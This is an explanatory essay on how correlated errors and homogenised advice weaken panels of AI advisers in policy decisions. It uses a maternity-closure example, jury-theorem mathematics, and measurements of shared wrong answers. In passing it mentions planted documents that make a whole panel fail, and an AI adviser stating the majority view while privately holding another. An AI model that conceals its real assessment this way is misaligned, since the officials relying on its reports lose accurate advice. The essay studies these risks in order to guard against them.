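# Safeguards against correlated and homogenised advice from several AI systems in policy decisions

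## Why agreement among AI advisers can mislead

Government departments and companies now put questions to large language models, AI systems trained on large collections of writing to generate text. Some put the same question to several models and compare the answers, much as a patient might seek a second medical opinion. An *advisory panel* is two or more AI systems that receive the same question so that their answers can inform one decision. A conclusion that several advisers reach separately is safer than one from a single adviser only if they would not all have made the same mistake, and AI systems from different companies have a lot in common. Safeguards against correlated and homogenised advice are methods for assessing how strongly a panel's agreement supports its conclusion, and for ensuring that decision-makers still see objections and alternatives.

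Suppose a health ministry is considering whether to close its smallest maternity units. An official describes the situation to five AI systems, each from a different developer, and asks what the ministry should do. All five recommend closing every unit with fewer than 400 births a year and sending the mothers to larger hospitals. The official must brief the minister by the evening, and the obvious thing to report is that all five systems support closure. How much weight should the minister give their agreement?

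Suppose an official consults five AI systems, each of which gives wrong advice on one question in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong together about once in 100,000 questions. If they always make the same mistakes, all five will be wrong together once in ten, and the official has in effect consulted one adviser. Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes, and the official cannot tell where by rereading the answers. *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, notes that a shared failure looks from the outside just like successful corroboration, because in both cases several systems reach one confident conclusion with no warning.

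*Correlated error* is the tendency of advisers to be wrong on the same questions, or to give the same wrong answer, more often than independent advisers would. Shared wrong answers matter most to the official, because five systems that were wrong in different ways would disagree, and the disagreement would be a warning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Overall agreement would be a poor measure of correlated error, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right.

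The phrase "more often than independent advisers would" is difficult to apply because some questions are hard for everyone, and models that fail on the same hard questions will seem linked even if nothing else connects them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) therefore argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excess agreement depends on a choice of baseline. That choice matters a great deal for measurement but less to the minister, because an error shared by all five systems does the same damage whatever its cause.

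*Monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike, is a wider problem than a badly chosen panel. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the first formal treatment, in 2021. Hiring is the usual example: if every employer uses the same model, an applicant it screens out is rejected everywhere. Monoculture also weakens a ministry's outside checks, because the consultants, the hospital association and the health ministry of a neighbouring country may all have asked the same systems. In *AI in Government*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prue (2025) imagines several governments whose AI systems all misread minor military drills as preparation for war, so that each capital receives the same urgent advice. The post calls the scenario somewhat absurd, but the mechanism is plausible and could operate in much less dramatic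 cases.

### How separately built models come to share errors

Overlapping training text is the most familiar explanation for shared errors. Developers train all the major models on large parts of the public internet, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, lists this first among its candidate causes, which also include the transformer, the neural-network design common to the leading models. Training text contains mistakes, and models can reproduce them, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out. For example, an early estimate of the danger in small maternity units might be too high, and newspapers and official reports might repeat it for twenty years before anyone corrects it. Five models whose training text contains the estimate a thousand times and the correction twice may well all repeat the estimate.

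A buyer will struggle to check whether AI advisers were trained on overlapping data. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model. But *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that access to the weights does not bring access to the training data. A description of the model's later tuning cannot replace an account of the text it was first trained on.

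That later tuning, or post-training, is a second cause. Developers adjust a freshly trained model so that it follows instructions and gives answers that people rate highly. If several companies reward similar answers, their models may converge on similar kinds of answers, including how confident they sound. Post-training can also reduce some common misconceptions that models pick up from their training text, so its net effect on a panel is hard to predict. In the maternity case, the ministry could get five firm recommendations based on thin evidence if raters everywhere prefer firmness to an admission of uncertainty.

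Developers also train models on the output of other models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique widely used and legitimate, for instance when a company makes a cheaper version of its own model, but accuses three Chinese laboratories of using it on Anthropic's Claude in breach of its terms. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) reviews more than 300 papers, patents and other records and describes distillation from American models as mainstream practice in Chinese industry. DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, according to a report that The Indian Express relayed in *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest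 models*. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are two brands from two countries, but one may have been trained on the other's answers, including the wrong ones. If the ministry puts both on a panel, this matters regardless of the legal dispute over such training.

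Other causes of agreement lie in how the systems were consulted. The official sent all five the same prompt. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) cites earlier work in which models changed their judgments in response to the order of the options, an anchoring figure or a decoy alternative. If the prompt listed closure first and opened with the high cost per birth in small units, all five systems were exposed to the same influence.

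The systems may also rely on the same documents. Many AI products search the web before they answer, and five searches for evidence on small maternity units may return the same prominent review. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) warns that such agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation, and that the common source becomes harder to spot as one system summarises another's summary. The same problem would arise with five human experts who had all read only that review.

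The official can address the last two causes right away by rewording the question and giving different systems different documents. The ministry can't change what the developers trained their models on, so it can only choose which models to ask and how far to discount their agreement.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

The ministry's question contains several others, including whether fewer newborns would die if the small units closed, and how many women would then live more than an hour from a hospital. Both of these have right answers, even if nobody has worked them out, and the danger is that the AI advisers share the same error.

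AI systems can get travel times wrong, but outcome data cannot settle how much extra travel for families in remote valleys is fair in exchange for safer births elsewhere. Vardi and Sedoc observe that objective correctness may be unavailable or undefined for many recommendations. If five systems agree on this trade-off, their agreement shows only that they weigh it in the same way. If five patients' associations agreed, the minister would at least learn something about whether the public would accept the policy. Agreement among AI systems does not provide even that information, because they represent nobody.

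On questions of value, the danger is *homogenised advice*, which covers a narrower range of options, reasons or values than the question allows, whether or not any of it is false. All five systems might describe the evidence on closure accurately and still leave out midwife-led units, rotating specialist staff, or paid lodging near the large hospital in the last weeks of pregnancy. They might treat cost and safety as the only considerations and never mention that residents may see the maternity unit as part of what keeps their town alive. The minister would then choose from an incomplete set of options, and checking the advice for false statements would not reveal what was missing.

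Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, study requests that have many acceptable answers. They distinguish between one model repeating itself and different models producing much the same thing. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenge the central evidence without settling whether the phenomenon is real.

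Shared error and homogenised advice call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. To guard against shared error, the official needs a check that does not fail in the same way as the models, such as hospital records or a statistician who has not seen their answers. If the advisers then agree on the right figure, that is a good result. When the concern is homogenised advice, the agreement is itself the problem. A majority vote among the five systems may improve an estimate of infant mortality, but the same vote on what the ministry ought to care about removes the minority's options. Jo and colleagues list both robustness to error and the reflection of plural norms among the reasons for wanting diversity, and it is easy to get one while believing one has the other. Most policy questions involve both, so the official would do well to separate the factual question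 from the question of priorities before sending either to anyone.

### Copies, roles and different developers

People use words like "council" for arrangements that differ a good deal in what their agreement can show.

The easiest way to get several AI opinions is to ask one model the same question several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers vary. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a working rule that many practitioners follow, that more samples and more agreement mean a more reliable answer, and notes that agreement can be high while the answer is wrong. Repeating the question does show whether a recommendation is unstable and so deserves little trust, but a model may also make the same mistake every time.

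Another arrangement gives one model several roles. Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision Making* (2026) suggests a subject expert, a sceptic, an implementation lead, a citation checker and a few others, with a synthesiser at the end, but cautions that such a council cannot force a model to produce true answers. Roles may well raise considerations that a single plain question would miss, so they are a natural thing to try against homogenised advice. However, they do little to correct an error the model learned in training, because the sceptic and the expert draw on the same training.

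Models from different developers are the most likely to make different errors, but they may still make the same ones. According to *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a consensus among nearly identical models offers little more than asking one of them repeatedly. Having different developers is weak evidence that models differ, because developers share so much text, technique and output. How much the leading models differ needs to be measured.

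### How organisations consult several models today

Some commercial products now let users consult a panel of AI models. Researcher, a report-writing agent in Microsoft's Copilot, has an early-access mode called Model Council that sends one question to OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude at the same time. Microsoft says the mode keeps each model's full report and adds a summary of where the two agree, where they differ and what each contributes alone. Keeping the full reports is sensible because a merged answer would hide disagreements. In a companion feature called Critique, which Microsoft announced in *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program*, Claude reviews GPT's draft before the user sees it. Perplexity, an AI search company, also has a Model Council in which several models answer one query. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* presents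 it as a way to help users decide which AI to trust for a given task.

Governments have built the means as well. Civil servants increasingly use language models to read and analyse policy documents, Leam (2026) writes in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, and several official platforms now offer more than one developer's models:

- USAi, a platform for US federal employees, lets them try multiple models on the same prompt.
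- GenAI.mil, the US defence department's platform, added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini on 31 August 2026, according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform* (2026).
- Australia's GovAI offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and has added Google, Nvidia and Writer, as iTnews reported in *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*.

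USAi presents its side-by-side comparison as a way to find the best model for a given job. FedScoop reported in *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity* that the US Energy Department widened its selection after a dispute between the defence department and Anthropic showed the danger of depending on one vendor. Both are good reasons to offer a choice of models, but neither requires that the models make different mistakes. A second supplier protects the department if the first one disappears, even if both models would give the same bad advice. An official who uses such a platform to confirm one model's advice with another's is using it for a purpose that its buyers may never have checked it suits.

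### Four families of safeguard

*Detecting correlation* means asking the candidate models questions with known answers, counting how often they get the same questions wrong, and using the result to choose the panel or to give its agreement less weight. It suits questions of fact, because errors can be counted only when the answer is known.

*Structured dissent* is any procedure that requires objections or rival options to be raised before a decision. The ministry might instruct one system to argue for keeping the small units open, or ask each system for the best option that the others left out.

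*Adversarial testing* is a search for questions, wordings or planted documents that make the whole panel fail at once. The ministry would want to run it before relying on the panel, and again when a developer replaces a model.

A *minority record* is a written entry that preserves an overruled position, with its reasons and source, for the decision-maker and later reviewers. If four systems favour closure and one does not, the briefing includes the fifth system's answer and reasons. If ambulances are arriving late three years later, an auditor can still find them there.

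The evidence on these safeguards is very uneven. Theory can work out what a panel of advisers is worth under stated assumptions, but it cannot show that today's models meet them. Measurements and tests on the models themselves mostly use questions with an answer key, which a ministry's questions seldom have. Some experiments let AI systems discuss a problem with one another. Others study groups of people who hear dissent, and those results may or may not carry over to a person reading dissent from a machine. Courts and other institutions have long recorded minority positions. Their records show that the practice can last, but it is much less clear whether decisions improved. Observed use is closest to the ministry's situation but hardest to interpret, because outsiders rarely know what an official typed into a chatbot or what difference the reply made. The argument over whether chatbots had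 any part in the US tariff formula of April 2025 was hard to settle for this reason.

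## What theory says about advisers who share errors

The mathematical case for asking several advisers dates to 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members are independent, meaning that learning one is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its reliability approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With enough tosses, more than half will almost always land on the correct side.

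A majority vote quickly becomes more accurate as more independent advisers join, provided each is right more often than not. Suppose the health ministry asks nine AI systems yes-or-no questions, such as whether closing its smallest maternity units would reduce newborn deaths, and each system is right 70% of the time. If the nine are independent, their majority is right about 90% of the time. With 25 such systems, the figure rises to about 98%.

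Unanimous agreement would be even stronger evidence. All nine independent systems would be right together on about 4% of questions and wrong together on about one in 50,000, so a unanimous answer would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But the ministry should expect few unanimous answers, because some disagreement is normal in a healthy panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions.

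### When all nine fail together

Independence is the condition most likely to fail, because AI systems learn from overlapping text even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why common causes like this usually make votes correlated. If one system answers correctly, that is some evidence that the shared text was accurate on this point, so the others are more likely to be right too. Likewise, an error by one system is a sign that the others may be wrong.

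A second hypothetical panel also has nine advisers who are each right 70% of the time. On 15% of questions, a mistake in their shared training text leads all nine to give the wrong answer. On the other 85%, they err independently. To be right 70% of the time overall, each adviser must be right on about 82% of those remaining questions (0.70 divided by 0.85). The majority is then right on almost 99% of them, or about 84% of all questions. Adding more such advisers could bring the 99% closer to 100%, but they would all still be wrong on the first 15%, so no vote among them can be right on more than 85% of all questions.

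The trap questions lower the majority's accuracy from 90% to 84%, but they do much more damage to the reliability of unanimous answers. The trapped panel agrees on the right answer in 14.8% of questions and on the wrong answer in 15.0%, so its unanimous verdicts are right only about half the time. When at least one adviser dissents, the majority is right more than 98% of the time, because the dissent shows that the question is not a trap. Real traps will rarely catch every system, and one that catches seven out of nine would leave two dissenters who are right. Still, the example shows how a lone objection can make the majority's answer more credible, and why a minister should not treat "all nine agree" as the strongest report an official could bring.

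The trapped panel is also unanimous too often, on about 30% of questions instead of 4%. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit". An official could check for one without knowing the right answers, but easy questions also produce unanimity, and researchers disagree about how to adjust for them.

### The effective number of advisers

To say how much of the panel is redundant, statisticians start with the correlation between two advisers' errors, written φ. It is 0 when one adviser's errors carry no information about the other's, and 1 when the two always fail on the same questions. For two advisers with the same error rate e,

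φ = (probability that both are wrong − e²) / (e × (1 − e)).

In the trapped panel, each adviser's error rate e is 0.30. Two advisers are both wrong on all the traps (0.15) and, by coincidence, on a few ordinary questions (0.85 × 0.176², or about 0.026), so the probability that both are wrong is about 0.176. For independent advisers it would be 0.09. Dividing the difference, 0.086, by 0.30 × 0.70 gives a φ of about 0.41.

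The *effective number of advisers* is the number of independent advisers that would carry as much information as the actual correlated panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates it for AI panels with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of advisers and φ is the average error correlation over all pairs. The formula is based on how much the share of wrong advisers varies from question to question. If the k advisers are independent, the variance of that share is the variance of a single adviser's error divided by k. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (k − 1)φ, because each adviser tends to err on the same questions as the other k − 1. The effective number is the number of independent advisers that would give the same variance.

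For the trapped panel, the formula gives an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.41), or about 2.1. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ, here about 2.4. Even if the ministry consulted a thousand such systems, it would have the equivalent of fewer than three independent ones. A φ of 0.41 is plausible, since Kohli measured 0.39 among nine models from seven model families.

The effective number is not a guide to accuracy. The trapped panel has an effective number of two, but its majority is right as often as that of about five independent advisers. A majority of seven independent advisers would be right 87% of the time, which the trapped panel could not match at any size. The formula works best when all pairs are about equally correlated. If a panel contains three near-copies and six unrelated systems, the average φ describes neither group well.

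### What correlation does in general

Errors can be linked in many ways besides the trapped panel. Political scientists and economists have studied these since the 1980s, and *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews their work. In 1989 Boland and colleagues showed that one highly influential source can cap a group's accuracy however large the group becomes. Krishna Ladha's 1992 paper gave conditions, in terms of average competence and overall dependence, under which a majority is still more accurate than its average member. He also showed that negative correlation helps, because if advisers tend to err on different questions, another is likely to be right when one is wrong. Dietrich and List found in 2004 that a group relying on a few imperfect sources cannot become more reliable than those sources by adding voters. The same limit applies to five AI systems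 that all read the same review of small maternity units.

Later results are more encouraging than the trapped panel might suggest. Pivato showed in 2017 that a large electorate can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters shrinks as the electorate grows. A country can come close to meeting this condition, since people in distant towns have little to do with one another. A ministry consulting AI systems would probably find this harder, because a handful of developers supply most of the leading models. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced the independence assumption with premises they consider defensible and concluded that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The trapped panel also becomes more accurate as it grows, but its accuracy never passes 85%.

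Even that modest conclusion depends on the form of the correlation. Kaniovski (2008) describes juries with positively correlated votes whose verdicts get worse as members are added, until the jury reaches a certain size. According to Braha and de Aguiar, his later work stresses that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation are not enough to determine how often the majority is right.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses a model with no sharp division between traps and ordinary questions. Each AI system's chance of error depends on a hidden factor common to all the systems, such as the difficulty of the question, plus noise of its own. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu prove that with any positive correlation in this model, the panel's error rate stays above a fixed floor however many systems join. If the advisers have the same individual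 accuracy (70%) and correlation (φ = 0.41) as the trapped panel, the formula puts the floor at about 25%. An unlimited panel of this kind is therefore right about 75% of the time, against 85% for an unlimited version of the trapped panel. An official who knew only the accuracy and correlation of the advisers could not tell which kind of panel had been consulted.

Turkmen and colleagues also conclude that the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models if their errors were independent. When errors are correlated, a weaker model that fails on different questions can add more to the panel than a stronger one that repeats the mistakes of models already chosen. The weaker model still has to be reasonably good, because several weak advisers can overrule a strong one in a plain majority vote.

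### The ceiling set by common failures

The *common failure rate*, β, is the share of questions on which every member of the panel is wrong. If the ministry uses a method that ends by picking one member's answer, the method's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, because when every member is wrong, whichever answer it picks is wrong. This limit applies to a majority vote and to an official who reads all nine answers and adopts the most convincing.

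Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that this ceiling was known long before language models, and uses it to work out in advance what a panel could add. The most that any picking method can gain over the best single adviser is that adviser's error rate minus β. Suppose the ministry's best system is wrong on 12% of questions and the whole panel is wrong together on 8% (β). A method that always picked a correct answer when the panel offered one would gain four percentage points, and any real method would gain less. If consulting the panel costs more than a four-point gain is worth, the ministry need not consider it further.

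Chen shows that β cannot, in general, be estimated from pairwise correlations, which are easier to find in published work. The example compares two panels of three advisers, in which each adviser is wrong half the time. In the "even" panel the number of wrong advisers is always even, and in the "odd" panel it is always odd.

| Number of advisers wrong | Even panel | Odd panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 |
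| Exactly one | 0 | 3/4 |
| Exactly two | 3/4 | 0 |
| All three (β) | 0 | 1/4 |

Within each row, every adviser is equally likely to be among those who are wrong. In the even panel, any given pair of advisers is wrong together in a third of the cases where exactly two fail, or on 1/4 of questions. In the odd panel, a pair is wrong together only when all three advisers are wrong, which also happens on 1/4 of questions. Two independent advisers who are each wrong half the time would both be wrong on 1/4 of questions too. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero in both panels, and the Kish formula gives an effective number of three advisers for each. Yet β is 0 in the even panel and 1/4 in the odd one.

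The two panels also show that β should not be used to rank panels. The even panel's advisers never all fail together, but its majority is wrong on 3/4 of questions because two advisers usually fail together and outvote the third. The odd panel's majority is right on 3/4 of questions, which is as high as its ceiling allows. A low β means that at least one adviser is usually right, but it doesn't help the official recognise which one.

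Pairwise figures can also mislead about real panels of AI systems. Chen found that 67 AI models all failed on about 5% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. He also proves that when every model gets some questions wrong, such predictions get worse as the panel grows. The correlation and error rates give β exactly for two advisers, but the prediction can be far too low for nine or more. The ministry can instead count how often all the systems fail together on questions whose answers it already knows.

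Whether retraining can lower β depends on why the models fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* distinguishes two reasons why several models trained on one dataset might all fail on the same case. The first is chance in the training process, in which case training again with fresh randomness may produce a model that gets the case right. The second is that the data contain nothing that would reveal the right answer, as when a small group of people is missing from them entirely. Retraining on the same data won't reliably fix that, and the only general remedy is more data. For example, if the models' training text contains nothing about island communities with no winter ferry, a tenth model trained on it will probably give the same bad advice about them as the first nine.

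### When many decision-makers use the same adviser

The cases so far involve one ministry consulting several advisers. In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same adviser, so if it fails badly, they all fail with it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can also do harm when nothing unusual happens, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

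In the model, two hospitals each want to hire one obstetrician from the same list of applicants. Each can have its own staff rank the applicants or buy a ranking from the same vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but it is identical for both buyers, whereas the staff rankings are independent of each other. The hospitals then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

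If both hospitals use the vendor, the one that hires second gets the second name on the vendor's list. If it had ranked the applicants itself, it would often have had a different first choice and so benefited from an independent opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on the same list. The second is that the hospital that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave the best applicant available.

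The proof starts with a vendor no more accurate than the staff. By the first condition, a hospital whose rival uses the vendor then does better with its own staff's ranking. Now let the vendor improve until that hospital would do equally well on average with either ranking. By the second condition, a hospital that uses its own staff does better if its rival does the same. Both hospitals would therefore be better off if neither used the vendor than if both did. If the vendor improves very slightly more, each hospital strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but together they still hire worse doctors than before the vendor existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

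The harm in their examples is small. With three applicants and one common set of assumptions about errors, the total quality of those hired falls by about 4%. In an example with three employers, each employer's result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The harm also doesn't always occur. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference when the rankings are equally accurate, and in a case with fifteen applicants an employer does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The theorem therefore shows that better advice for each decision-maker doesn't always mean better decisions overall, but it doesn't show that shared advice usually does harm.

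Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics make too much of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they point out that the alternative is seldom a set of independent judges, since human recruiters share biases and rival algorithms often learn from overlapping data. They also argue that employers who would gain from an independent opinion will seek one. They cite a result that, in a setting where employers choose freely among ranking methods, total welfare is always at least half of the best achievable and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market. A guarantee of half is not very reassuring by itself, so it matters a lot how rare the bad cases are.

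Hedden and Raghavan's most constructive argument is that a shared adviser can be built by combining many different ones. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, they compared employers who all used one ordinary estimate of each applicant, employers who each used a separate estimate, and employers who all used the average of those separate estimates. The shared average did best, the separate estimates came close behind, and the ordinary shared estimate was clearly worst. The shared average is in effect an advisory panel whose pooled answer everyone uses. However, the simulations gave each separate estimate its own independent error, an assumption that they criticise elsewhere. If the estimates shared errors, averaging would not reduce the shared part.

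They consider lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. Someone who always picks the option that looks best learns nothing about the others. If every region asks the same AI system and it recommends closing small maternity units, it might be that no region tries midwife-led units, and then nobody will find out whether they work. Regions with different advisers would probably try different things without anyone planning it. This seems to me the strongest reason to want variety in public policy, because governments learn much from one another's experiments.

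### Values, discussion and new answers

All these results assume there is a standard by which one answer is in fact better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems. The results apply to the ministry's question about newborn deaths. Whether they also apply to the question of how much extra travel is fair depends on whether that question has a correct answer, which philosophers dispute. Even if it does, the ministry doesn't have the correct answers it would need to calculate φ or β.

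Most of the models also assume that the advisers answer separately. If the ministry shows the fourth system what the first three said, the fourth may follow them and add nothing. Economists have known since the early 1990s that even perfectly rational people can do this. After a few identical choices, each newcomer has good reason to ignore private evidence and join the rest, so an early mistake can persist. Braha and de Aguiar model voters who repeatedly copy or oppose one another under the influence of a few committed leaders. These interactions can make the majority less accurate than if the voters had listened only to the leaders. But the voters in the model exchange no reasons or evidence, whereas a real discussion might correct an error that a vote would have kept. An adviser might also state the majority view while privately holding another, and none of these models account for that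 possibility.

The ceiling of 1 − β applies only to methods that pick a member's answer. In a trapped panel of a hundred advisers, unanimity would almost never occur except on the traps, so an official who somehow knew this could reverse every unanimous yes or no and be right nearly every time. A more realistic way to exceed the ceiling is to write a new answer. One system might have the travel times right and the birth rates wrong, and another the reverse, so that both recommend the wrong closures. An official or another AI system could combine the correct parts into a recommendation that no member made. But a synthesis can also be wrong when every member was right, which cannot happen with a method that only picks among their answers.

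## How far current models share errors, and how to tell

The value of an advisory panel depends on how often its members are wrong together and how often they then give the same wrong answer. These rates cannot be derived from theory, so researchers have measured them by putting the same test questions to many models. The models err together much more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Researchers disagree about how much of that overlap remains after allowing for questions that are hard for everyone, and their estimates depend heavily on who decides which questions are hard.

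### Counting shared wrong answers

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. Stanford University's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM, where every question has three wrong options, the figures were 60% and 33%.

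Models can easily share more wrong answers than they would by choosing at random. Exam writers include wrong options that look right, and two students who misunderstand a question in the obvious way will choose the same one. Some of the 60% therefore reflects the questions rather than any special link between the models.

Some matches are too close for that explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. An official who consulted both would have gained almost no independent check on either one's errors, and could not have known this from the brand names.

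Pairs of models from the same company shared more wrong answers than other pairs, by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on HELM. On HELM, a pair's agreement on errors was about five points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for the company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. The models they tested included Meta's Llama 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, both from late 2024.

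This trend is a problem for a ministry that would naturally plan to take the best model from each of five developers. But part of the trend may come from the tests. Some of the questions that strong models still get wrong probably have a faulty answer key, and on those the strong models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

In a task closer to a real decision, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each picked one of the models at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That figure would have been 0.3% if employers had chosen applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model. The models' judgments were therefore correlated but far from identical. Some of this correlation is harmless, since employers who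 all judged well would also agree about the weakest applicants.

### A panel of nine and a market of sixty-seven

Kohli studied a panel of nine models from seven families, small enough for an official to assemble. Most of the models date from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, but the panel also included the older GPT-4o. Each model labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority label as correct.

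This panel's error correlation of 0.39 gives it an effective number of 2.2 advisers. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But an official could not simply have used the best member instead, because identifying it requires knowing the correct answers.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (91%). When at least one model dissented, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Unanimity raised the odds that the majority was right from about 2.6 to 1 to about 10 to 1. But nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in only about one in 5,000 unanimous cases, while these models were wrong in one in eleven. On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels,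 so an official would at least have seen that they disagreed.

The correlation was hard to remove. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers all left the effective number at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9, and so did keeping only the best model from each family. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. But Kohli gave every model the same new wording each time, so the results don't show whether wording the question differently for each model would help.

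Panels of people did better, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three datasets, but this comparison probably overstates the human result. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred for each pair, rather than following ten individuals through the whole test. More importantly, the answer key is the majority view of the same hundred people. If most of them make the same mistake about a pair, the mistake counts as correct and any model that avoids it is marked wrong, so the method cannot detect errors that most people share.

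Chen asked how often a whole market of models fails at once, using a pool of 67 models from 21 providers as of mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model tested failed on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems already mentioned, a common failure rate (β) of 5.2%. Because 17 is a small number, a few faulty answer keys would change the rate noticeably. If five of those problems had faulty keys, it would fall below 4%. Chen repeated the count with 18 models on programming and 52 on multiple-choice science.

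| Questions | Number of questions | All models wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | below 3% |
| Science, written answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |

The two science rows are the most useful for judging the other studies. Chen removed the options from 79 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions and asked the models to write their answers. Joint failures rose from about zero to 12.7%, although the scientific content was the same, probably because the models could no longer guess from the options. If 52 models knew nothing about a question and guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss is about one in three million. A large pool will therefore almost always contain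 a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, even if no model in it understands the question. A ministry that asks "What should we do about the small maternity units?" gives the models no options to guess from. However, a panel of five AI models marked the written answers, and the panel may share errors of its own.

### When the question is hard for everyone

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They asked what happens to the excess agreement if the baseline of independence, the model of how often unconnected advisers would agree anyway, includes the difficulty of each question as well as the accuracy of each model. For this they used *item response theory*, a method from psychology for analysing exams. In its simplest form,

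probability that model j answers question i correctly = σ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ).

θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The theory assumes that once ability and difficulty are fixed, the models answer independently. To test this, the researchers subtract the predicted probability from each actual result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and check whether the differences for two models are correlated. They also give each answer option its own difficulty, so that a tempting wrong option counts as a feature of the question.

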